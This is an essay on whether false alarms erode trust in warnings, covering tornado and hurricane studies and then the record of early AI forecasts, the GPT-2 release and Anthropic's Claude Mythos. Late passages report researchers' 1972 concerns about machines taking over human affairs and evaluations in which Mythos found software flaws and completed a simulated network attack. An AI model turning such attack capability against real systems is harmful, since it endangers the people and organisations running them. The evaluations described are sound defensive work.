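Tornado warnings are useful for studying this question because forecasters issue many of them and about three in four are false alarms. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. The share of false warnings, called the false-alarm ratio, varies by place.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) used those differences to study American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much areas typically differ), they estimated 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. The result held when they measured the share over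 different areas and periods.

Deaths are a better measure than people's accounts of what they did, because they don't depend on anyone's memory. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning. If tornadoes are harder to detect in some places, for example, those places could have both more false alarms and more deaths for reasons unrelated to trust in warnings.

Forecasters also cannot reduce false alarms without missing more tornadoes. After 2011 they raised their threshold for issuing a warning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. False alarms fell from 73 to 70 percent of warnings, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about fell from 75 to 58 percent. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that both false alarms and missed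 tornadoes lowered trust in the Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to future warnings.

### What residents did in a storm

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households in counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning and asked people what they had done (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015). They completed 804 interviews after 17 storms, finishing within a month of each.

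People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to act. The published coefficients imply that when a county's false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39 percent lower. Other factors mattered as much or more. The odds of acting were over 50 percent lower for people with no family emergency plan, about the same difference the model would predict for a false-alarm ratio nearly 40 percentage points higher.

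Trainor and colleagues rightly urged caution about the result. Only 11 percent of the households they tried to reach took part, and the sample overrepresented women, white people and people over 65. The false-alarm ratio was the same for everyone in a county, so the 804 interviews provide at most 17 different values of it. Some other difference among those counties could have produced the pattern.

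The same people had little idea how often their local warnings were false. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), 65 percent answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings were false in most of the areas. Their ratings did not predict whether they took protective action.

They also disagreed about what a false alarm is. About 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, and 35 percent described a warning without good cause, which for some meant a lie. Another 7 percent were thinking of siren tests and malfunctions.

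### Why the tornado studies disagree

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four online surveys from the summer of 2016, covering 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States, where most American tornado deaths occur. Participants guessed that 39 percent of their local tornado warnings were false. The true average for their counties was 87 to 88 percent, and about 30 percent of participants lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. Neither a county's actual false alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether participants had taken protective action.

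| Study | Response measured | Where the actual ratio was higher | Where people thought the ratio was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Deaths and injuries | More casualties | Not measured |
| Trainor and colleagues | Reported action in a storm within the past month | Less action | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Reported action after a past warning | No clear difference | Slightly more action |

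The studies may disagree partly because they covered different places. In the Southeast the false alarm ratio was high almost everywhere, so Lim and colleagues were often comparing counties where nearly all warnings are false with counties where all of them are. They could have missed an effect that appears as the ratio rises from 50 to 80 percent. Memory may matter too, because Trainor and colleagues asked about one recent storm, while people in the later surveys could have been recalling a warning from long before.

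Official false-alarm statistics also do not match what residents experience. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if the tornado strikes outside the warned area or period, but someone who sees the wreckage in the next town may think the forecasters were right. Barnes and colleagues argued in *False alarms and close calls* (2007) that, for such reasons, the official figures misstate the true number of false alarms. They also questioned the conventional belief that false alarms make people less willing to respond.

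The last column of the table is surprising, since people who think false alarms are common should be less likely to act. Lim and colleagues found that the odds of having acted rose by about 1 percent for each extra point in a person's guess of how common false alarms are. People who often take shelter may notice more false alarms, in which case acting raises the guess rather than the guess leading people to act. The question is open, because Jauernic and van den Broeke found in 2017 that people who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter.

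In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, people gave mixed answers about how false alarms would affect them. Fifty-eight percent agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, 44 percent that they would be more critical of future warnings, and 38 percent that they would second-guess them. The first two figures add up to more than 100 percent, so some people expected both to listen more and to be more critical. Their main feelings after a false alarm were relief and gratitude, and they were no angrier than during the warning itself.

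If residents do not know their county's false-alarm ratio, it is hard to see how it could change their behavior. Trainor and colleagues suggest that people's experience of false alarms may affect what they do even when they cannot report it accurately. Or the counties may differ in some other way that nobody has measured. The casualty figures make faulty memory an unlikely explanation, but they don't show which of these two explanations is right.

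### Hurricane evacuations in South Carolina

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, and both came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports interviews that Dow and her fellow geographer Susan Cutter conducted with 271 residents less than two weeks after Fran. Forty-two percent had evacuated for Bertha and 60 percent for Fran, and 76 percent had made the same decision both times.

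Dow concluded that false alarms played only a minor role in decisions to stay. When asked about a future hurricane, 21 percent of respondents said they would stay, but 81 percent of that group had also stayed for both storms in 1996. Only a few of them gave the recent misses as a reason, while far more thought their homes were safe.

The rise from 42 to 60 percent does not rule out a false-alarm effect, because Fran was the stronger storm. Even more people might have left for Fran without Bertha. Dow also reported that residents no longer regarded official advice as reliable, a harm that evacuation rates do not measure. They relied on the Weather Channel, a cable television station, and made up their own minds.

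Three years later, the same researchers ran a better test by following up 123 residents of Horry County, which had had a series of near misses (Dow and Cutter 2000, *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd*). Between 38 and 46 percent of this group had evacuated for each of the three hurricanes from 1996 to 1998, but 84 percent evacuated for Floyd in September 1999. In general, 27 percent believed that the governor overestimated hurricane risks, and 31 percent believed that local television did.

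These 123 people had volunteered for further surveys, so they probably cared more about hurricanes than their neighbors did. In a random telephone survey of the whole coast, 64 percent had left for Floyd, which was still the highest rate in the state since 1989. Floyd was very powerful before it weakened, and people said its strength had convinced them to leave.

The share of the group that evacuated fell from 17 percent for Dennis, just before Floyd, to 7 percent for Irene, the month after, although Dennis and Irene had similar maximum winds. This could be a sign of fatigue. Many evacuees had spent hours in traffic jams during Floyd, so they may have been tired of evacuating rather than distrustful of the forecast. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes research showing that the kind of near miss affects whether people prepare for the next disaster.

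### Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can vary the number of false alarms between groups and keep everything else the same. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose 1984 book made "cry wolf" a standard term in this research, warned participants in stages that an electric shock was coming. In his basic design, they had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began, so he added time pressure in a later experiment to see whether fear and protective behavior would respond differently to false alarms. Unlike most public warnings, these concerned an immediate, personal threat that was certain to be resolved within minutes, which made the effect of false alarms easier to study.

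In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students manage road maintenance for an imaginary town over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting paid off whenever the chance of frost was at least 20 percent. A computer aid advised the students each night, recommending salt when the chance of frost reached 10 percent for some groups and 20, 30 or 40 percent for others.

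A higher threshold produced fewer false alarms but more missed frosts. In the table, trust is on a scale from 1 to 6, and a compliance score of 1.00 means people acted no more in line with the advice than a group that received none.

| Chance of frost at which the aid advised salt | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Frosts it missed | Trust | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 of 18 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
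| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 of 18 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 of 18 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 of 18 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

People followed the advice less when 68 percent of it was false than when 64 percent was. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes this as the first controlled evidence the researchers knew of for a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, though only a moderate one. The decisions of the group with the most false alarms had an expected cost about $37 a night higher than the next group's, a difference of less than 4 percent. Cutting false alarms from 64 to 60 percent made no significant difference, and stating the probability of frost helped more than cutting false alarms did.

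Some of that effect was good judgment. People who ignored the most cautious aid were often right, because salting cost more than it saved when the chance of frost was 10 or 15 percent. With the least cautious aid, compliance fell back to 1.00 even though trust was highest, probably because the aid missed most of the frosts. People can therefore say they trust a source without following its advice.

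Explaining why false alarms were acceptable did not help either. In an earlier version of the task, the experimenters told some students that following the advice would sometimes mean salting on nights without frost, but would benefit them in the long run. These students did not trust the advice more or make better decisions than students who had heard no explanation.

Driving experiments have also produced mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were highly reliable. In other simulator experiments, drivers complied less with systems that gave more false alarms.

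### Sirens and pandemics

People receive warnings of tornadoes, or of imaginary frosts, often enough to learn how good the warnings are. Other warnings concern events that most people will never experience. In Carnation, a small town in Washington State, an evacuation siren has gone off falsely so many times that a resident told Nautilus she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. This is the false-alarm effect, but one account cannot show how common her reaction is. It does fit the distinction that tornado survey respondents drew between a warning with no cause, like the faulty siren's, and a forecaster's warning of a real storm.

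Pandemic warnings are harder to classify. The World Health Organization declared a flu pandemic in June 2009, and critics accused it of exaggeration when the disease turned out milder than many people had feared. The warning was not strictly a false alarm, because the pandemic did arrive. It is also hard to tell whether the episode weakened later warnings, because a person who refuses a flu vaccine the following winter may distrust the health authorities, doubt that the vaccine is safe, or have reasonably concluded that the flu going around is mild. Researchers also have only one 2009 pandemic to study, whereas they can compare hundreds of counties with different tornado records.

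### From weather warnings to the ice-age story

In almost all of these studies, the same source warns the same people repeatedly, and they soon learn whether it was right. Counties in the southeastern surveys had received about 13 tornado warnings each in five years. By contrast, most people who hear the ice-age story today never saw the original articles, and the forecasters were mostly different people from those who warn about warming now. Listeners also hear it as a story about a failed prediction rather than a warning they once acted on.

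The listener therefore has only an impression of the scientists' record, not experience of it. The closest comparison is research on perceived false-alarm ratios, where the tornado evidence is weakest. One team found no link to behavior, another found a slightly positive one and a third found a negative one. The drop in sheltering that Trainor and colleagues measured was associated with actual local false alarms, so a second-hand anecdote about magazines from 1975 may not have the same effect.

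Trainor and colleagues also found that people who trusted their local weather forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, while the actual false alarm ratio had no significant effect on what people thought. Noticing many false alarms could make people trust forecasters less, but if that mainly explained the link, people in counties with more false alarms should have reported more of them. It seems more likely that people judged the record partly by how much they already trusted the forecasters.

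Motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept arguments because they suit one's side or one's wishes, would explain why the ice-age story has lasted when its factual basis is so thin. Americans of both parties could read the same issues of *Newsweek* in 1975, yet nearly all the contrarian climate claims in Congress come from Republicans. If the argument came from experience alone, politicians would probably not divide so sharply. But this is weak evidence about why an ordinary listener believes the story, because the count covers all contrarian claims, not just the ice-age story, and politicians' job is to persuade. Some people who want strong climate policy have repeated the story too.

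An experiment could test the two explanations by telling the ice-age story to a random half of the participants and measuring trust in climate scientists before and after. If people are learning from a past error, the story should lower trust about equally among supporters and opponents of climate policy, and a correction should restore it. If they are reasoning toward a conclusion they already hold, the story should have little effect on supporters, and opponents who accept the correction should turn to another argument.

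None of the weather or laboratory studies tested AI forecasts or missed climate deadlines. Their results would apply most directly to a well-known person or company that repeatedly predicts an AI disaster within a short time, because the same audience would see each prediction fail, much as residents do with false tornado warnings. They would apply less directly to someone who dismisses today's AI researchers because others promised thinking machines in the 1960s. That person knows of the failed predictions only secondhand, as people do with the ice-age story.

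## What AI researchers predicted before 1990 and how it is remembered

AI's version of the ice-age story is that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s promised thinking machines within a few decades and the machines did not arrive. But those researchers included the field's founders. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. They thought ten scientists could make "a significant advance" in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves.

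Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, tried to judge the Dartmouth proposal by what people knew in 1955 and found that it didn't read as overconfident. Computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, and nobody had reason to suspect that understanding ordinary English would be much harder for them. Armstrong and his colleagues still thought the organizers should have admitted that parts of the plan might turn out to be hard.

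### The founders' forecasts

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, wanted to know whether past hype should make people discount current forecasts of human-level AI. To find out, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original sources. These are among the best known:

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | 1967 |
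| 1959 | I. J. Good | "A really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines will be able to do any human work within 20 years | 1980 |
| 1962 | I. J. Good | Machines will cause an explosive development in science | 1978 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | Researchers will have "substantially solved" AI within a generation | About 1997 |
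| 1970 | I. J. Good | A machine far more intelligent than any person | 1984 to 2004 |

Simon gave the 1957 talk, which he had written with Allen Newell. He also said that in "a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) describes the talk's predictions as covering about 10 years, but Simon attached that deadline only to narrower feats, such as winning at chess and composing good music. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

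Between 1962 and 1970, Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, moved his central guess from 1978 to 1994. This resembles the sliding deadlines that make some climate warnings hard to take seriously, although Good usually presented his dates as guesses. Minsky grew more confident over time. In 1961 he had said only that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his listeners' lifetime.

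### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted forecast comes from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage companies. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be technologically capable "of doing any work that a man can do". In the next sentence he predicted that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground and serving customers face to face.

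Comparative advantage explains why people can have jobs even if machines are better at everything. If a machine is a hundred times faster than a person at accounting but only twice as fast at digging, a company does best to give the machine the accounting and the person the digging. Simon was therefore forecasting which jobs people would still do in 1980, and he expected people to be only "somewhat less involved" in the daily work of organizations. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, admired Simon's essay as a vision of how people and machines would share work in the late twentieth century.

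Muehlhauser concludes from this context that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. That reading seems too generous, because the economic argument holds even if machines can do everything, so it does not weaken the technological claim. Simon also wrote in 1960 that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organization, a line the historian Thomas Haigh quotes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM). Machines still could not do this by 1985, so the forecast failed.

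The context shows that Simon was not warning of mass unemployment. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued that automation would cause serious unemployment in the long run. A 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books defended Simon's book on the subject against this argument, on the grounds that workers had not, on balance, lost their place in the labor market.

*Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in the online archive of failed predictions Boys Who Cried AI, quotes the sentence without the passage on jobs. It also dates the forecast to 1965, which makes its deadline five years too late. The omission is less misleading than James Schlesinger's shortening of the 1972 passage on ice ages, because Simon's forecast would still be wrong with the missing words restored.

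### Minsky and *Life* magazine

Minsky denied making the boldest forecast that people attribute to him. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted him as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, and that it would be a genius a few months later. Darrach wrote that the other AI researchers he checked with all agreed that such a machine would come, though many thought the timetable wishful and suggested 15 years.

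Muehlhauser collected the complaints that followed. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who helped lead the robot project, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that the team was changing computer systems during Darrach's visit and demonstrated nothing, so Darrach never saw the robot make the trip down the hall that the article describes.

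Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that, with the right equipment and instructions, the robot could explore the moon by itself for months, but according to the historian Daniel Crevier, it could barely navigate a straight corridor.

These errors make Minsky's denial believable but don't prove it. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky later recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him saying so dates from 1981. Minsky did write the 1967 forecast himself, and using it in place of the *Life* quotation moves his deadline from 1978 to about 1997, which was still wrong.

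Critics have reused the *Life* article much as they reused *Newsweek*'s "The Cooling World". Darrach mentioned that many computer scientists dismissed talk of independent computers as "cybernetic hoopla", and Peter Gwynne included caveats about climate science, but people who cite the articles usually leave such passages out. *Marvin Minsky*, from Boys Who Cried AI, presents the quotation as Minsky's own, sets its deadline at 1978 and does not mention that he denied it. *This week in The History of AI*, a post on the website AIWS.net, more carefully says that Minsky "was quoted" in the magazine.

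The worst distortion happened at different stages in the two cases. *Newsweek* made cooling sound more certain than it was, but later speakers wrongly described the article as a cover story and cooling as the scientific consensus. In the *Life* case, the journalist himself appears to have supplied the false forecast.

### Founders and doubters

In the cooling story, the press amplified the views of a small group of scientists, but that description fits early AI less well. Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy founded the three leading AI laboratories in the United States, and all four won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, in its first ten years. The equivalent in climate science would have been Jule Charney's panel predicting an ice age. A reader in 1967 would have been right to take Minsky's forecast as the view of leading AI experts.

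Other experts disagreed, some of them directly with the optimists. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that his general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Minsky added that he would bet on an existing IBM computer eventually reading handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked, "Will I live so long?" Shannon, who had helped organize the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI methods that Muehlhauser considers largely correct.

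No one knows how many researchers agreed with each side in the 1960s. Muehlhauser notes that the great majority of early AI papers give no timetable, and that doubters may have had less reason than optimists to write one down. He thinks he might have been swept up in the hype if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours at the time, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40.

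### The poll of 1972

The earliest known poll on the question came after researchers had seen about sixteen years of slow progress. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in AI or close to it. Donald Michie directed AI research at the University of Edinburgh. By Muehlhauser's account of the results, 27 percent expected a computer with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent expected one in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent thought it would take longer. (Rounding brings the total to 101.)

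Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that the median answer in Michie's 1972 poll was 50 years, further away than in almost all later surveys, whose medians were 30 to 40 years. By 1972, a forecast of human-level AI within 20 years was a minority view. It was still much more common than the expectation of a large cooling in the 1977 survey of climatologists, which only one of 19 panelists held. Most of the people in Michie's poll do not fit the claim that AI researchers have always promised success in twenty years.

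The second group's deadline, 2022, has passed, so 59 percent of the answers were too early, and the other 42 percent have not been shown wrong.

The poll has serious limits. Michie did not explain how he chose the 67 people, and AI Impacts, in *Michie Survey*, could not tell whether he had run the poll himself. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found in the archives that Michie had used the same questionnaire at a conference that June. The questionnaire's scale ran from five to fifty years and apparently had only five options, so people who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Muehlhauser found no sign that Michie had asked respondents how confident they were.

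### Which forecasts people collected

Armstrong and Sotala also analyzed a larger collection of forecasts that contractors assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization concerned with AI risk. Muehlhauser examined a version of this collection and found that about 70 percent of its 65 forecasts by individuals came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made five, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s made 18, and people whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 made 23. One of the futurists co-founded MIRI.

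The collectors therefore gathered the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. Machine-learning researchers searching their own networks might have found quite different ones. Grace also notes that people who make public predictions tend to be more optimistic than those who answer surveys, so a list of published forecasts will make a field look more optimistic than it is. Apart from Michie's poll, which had 63 usable answers, the collection included only eleven predictions from before 1980. The collectors also seem to have counted the poll twice, because *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) had reprinted the results.

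Lists of failed predictions are even more biased. The founders' forecasts failed regardless of what other researchers wrote at the time, but bias in the collections makes them a poor guide to how many researchers agreed with the founders.

### Lighthill's report and the AI winters

In 1972 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which published his survey with replies from other researchers in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He wrote that publicized predictions had gone "even farther than the expectations of the majority of workers in the field", and that the failure of those predictions had embarrassed these workers. This supports the idea that the public heard an exaggerated version of what researchers believed. But Lighthill also reported that "able and respected scientists" had written to him in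 1972 suggesting that human-scale intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000.

Lighthill thought it wise to compare earlier predictions with what had happened before believing the new ones. This is close to the argument from past false alarms, and here it was sound, because the old and new predictions came from the same field and concerned the same question, how soon machines would match people. By 2000 he had turned out to be right about the dates. His judgments about particular technologies were less accurate, such as his remark that reading handwriting by machine "appears completely out of reach".

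Lighthill was not an entirely neutral judge. According to Haigh, the council commissioned his report to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. British support for AI fell sharply afterwards, and histories often date the first AI winter to about this time. Haigh disputes that this winter happened. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, when the field was supposedly at its lowest. He accepts that a few famous laboratories may have suffered, and suspects that their members' memories shaped the story.

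Few people dispute the second AI winter. In the early 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task. One was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. In a later column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes how the bubble burst and a two-decade slump followed. Muehlhauser found that the hype of those years was mostly about commercial products. The MIRI collection has only three published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power.

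AI researchers had predicted the slump themselves. Introducing a panel in 1984, Drew McDermott warned of an "AI Winter" if the field did not discipline itself and educate the public. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT had told *Fortune* that the need for funding had once locked researchers into "ever-increasing exaggeration". A fair track record of AI researchers would count McDermott's warning as a correct prediction.

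### Early warnings of harm

Most of the failed forecasts were promises, which helped researchers raise money, whereas warnings could put their funding at risk. In June 1972 Michie brought ten men, most of them AI researchers, to the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. Rosamund Powell found that they listed dangers such as losing control of systems too complex to understand, "aids for political megalomaniacs" and "international cut-throat competition". They jointly concluded that the technology needed more time to develop, and they proposed no action. Powell argues that it was disingenuous of them to say it was too early, and that they did so partly because they feared for their funding.

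In *Nature* the following year, Michie warned that city dwellers might come to depend on systems nobody could fully understand or control, and he proposed audits of computer programs. He gave no date, and his warning applied only if such systems were built and put in charge, so neither he nor the group set a deadline that has passed.

Michie's poll also included a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Few researchers warned of such a risk in public at the time, but many evidently took it seriously. About three-quarters of the group also thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have seen a serious risk while expecting human-level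 AI to take that long, so their concern did not depend on the short timetables that later failed.

Some people made both promises and warnings, which weakens any defense that treats those who promised and those who warned as separate groups. Good, who kept giving dates for the arrival of a superior machine, also wrote that the human race might become redundant. The *Life* article quotes Minsky as saying that once computers got control "we might never get it back" and that, with luck, they might keep people as pets, but these quotations are as doubtful as the famous one. A critic can fairly cite Good's record against any early date he gave for the danger, but that record is weak evidence against the danger itself.

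Michie tried to arrange follow-up meetings in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not get enough money or participants. The historian Margaret Boden later wrote that McCarthy had refused to attend the 1972 meeting because it was too soon to speculate. Powell's archival documents show that McCarthy attended as an expert speaker.

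## Which warnings about AI have failed?

Nearly all the famous failed AI forecasts from before 1990 were promises rather than warnings. People who dismiss warnings about AI risk today also cite recent cases as failed warnings. They most often cite GPT-2, a text generator whose makers supposedly called it too dangerous to release. The full model came out nine months after the announcement and did no visible harm.

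### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-2

OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group, announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The program wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and could produce several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The researchers feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

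OpenAI called its 2019 decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model and promised to discuss the policy again in six months. The word "dangerous" does not appear in the announcement.

The claim appeared in the press the next day, in the headline and first sentence of *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), a report for the British newspaper The Independent. None of the OpenAI statements that Cockburn quoted contains the claim, and he left out the researchers' doubts about their own decision.

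Other researchers criticized OpenAI immediately. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argued for releasing the model, though its writer did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released it. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was right, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blamed the press, calling one version of the headline "overwrought".

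### The full release

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions so that people could study each one before the next came out. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8 percent of the full model's size and the May version about a quarter. A version about half the full size followed in August, and OpenAI released the full model on November 5 (Synced, 2019).

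OpenAI had by then "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted it could not know of every threat. Its partners had shown that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the half-size version. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model.

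As far as anyone knows, the warning about GPT-2 itself was a false alarm, though a mild and hedged one. Withholding the model probably made little difference, because other groups had released larger language models before November. The warning looks better as a claim about the technology. OpenAI's researchers expected more misuse once the text became more reliable and coherent, and by early 2026 the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman was describing a stream of AI-written security reports that were "obviously wrong or low quality". These reports are roughly the kind of mass-produced junk the researchers had in mind, although careless people may have sent more of them than malicious people did.

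OpenAI did not suggest in the announcement that GPT-2 could escape human control or kill anyone, so the episode is very weak evidence about warnings of that kind. It is better evidence about how AI companies decide what to release, and critics used it that way in 2026.

### GPT-2 as an argument against Anthropic

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could repair their software first.

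The 2019 phrase "too dangerous to release" came back at once. In *Anthropic's Mythos*, Trent compared announcements of this kind to catnip for technology journalists, but he also quoted Anthropic's official wording, that a "large increase in capabilities" had led it not to make the model "generally available". Even The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, an article largely sympathetic to Anthropic, opened by claiming that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", in quotation marks. The phrase was a headline writer's summary that came to be treated as a quotation, much as *Newsweek*'s page 64 article on global cooling came to be remembered as a cover story.

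Critics saw the warnings as a sales technique. Entrepreneur reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture". The blogger Joseph Crawford was reminded of GPT-2, which he more accurately remembered as "something close to too dangerous to release". Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* responded to an alarmed column by Thomas Friedman in *The New York Times*.

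On June 9, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners but released Fable 5, its first model of the same class for the general public. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the pattern "scare, hype, release" and pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, had gone on to Anthropic.

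Marcus is right that some of the same people withheld both models, seven years apart, so their record is relevant. Senator Barrasso, by contrast, was wrong to claim that "the same scientists" had predicted both cooling and warming. Marcus is less convincing when he treats the June release as a reversal. Anthropic had said in April that it planned to release models of this class once it had developed safeguards, and the version with the fewest restrictions remained limited to partners.

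### What Mythos found

The two cases differ most in the evidence. In 2019 OpenAI could show only convincing text and a list of possible abuses. Anthropic published technical details of some of the flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview also turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while an earlier Anthropic model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

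The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, but The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version later completed both.

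There is more dispute about how much the flaws matter in practice. Patrick Garrity, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of that year's total. Attackers had used only two of the 442. Anthropic had marked just 217 of its 37,966 listed findings as fixed. Garrity had suspected from the start that the project might be an overhyped marketing campaign.

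KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of these figures, found them correct but partly misread. The 217 are only the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's list. According to Anthropic (2026), developers had repaired 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects, or about one in eight. The count also omits whatever Microsoft, Cisco and other partners found and repaired in their own software. KIberblick noted that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, but KIberblick itself runs a flaw-finding service, so neither is disinterested.

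As with Y2K, the small number of attacks is weak evidence either way, because the flaws may have been unimportant or developers may have fixed them in time.

Developers who received the reports had very different experiences. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos in May. After hours of checking, only one proved to be a real vulnerability, and it was of low severity, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that volunteers then found 18 more flaws, including one that was 25 years old, which Mythos had evidently missed. In a later scan with Anthropic's tool, 41 of 45 findings were real problems, but *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes them as mostly trivial.

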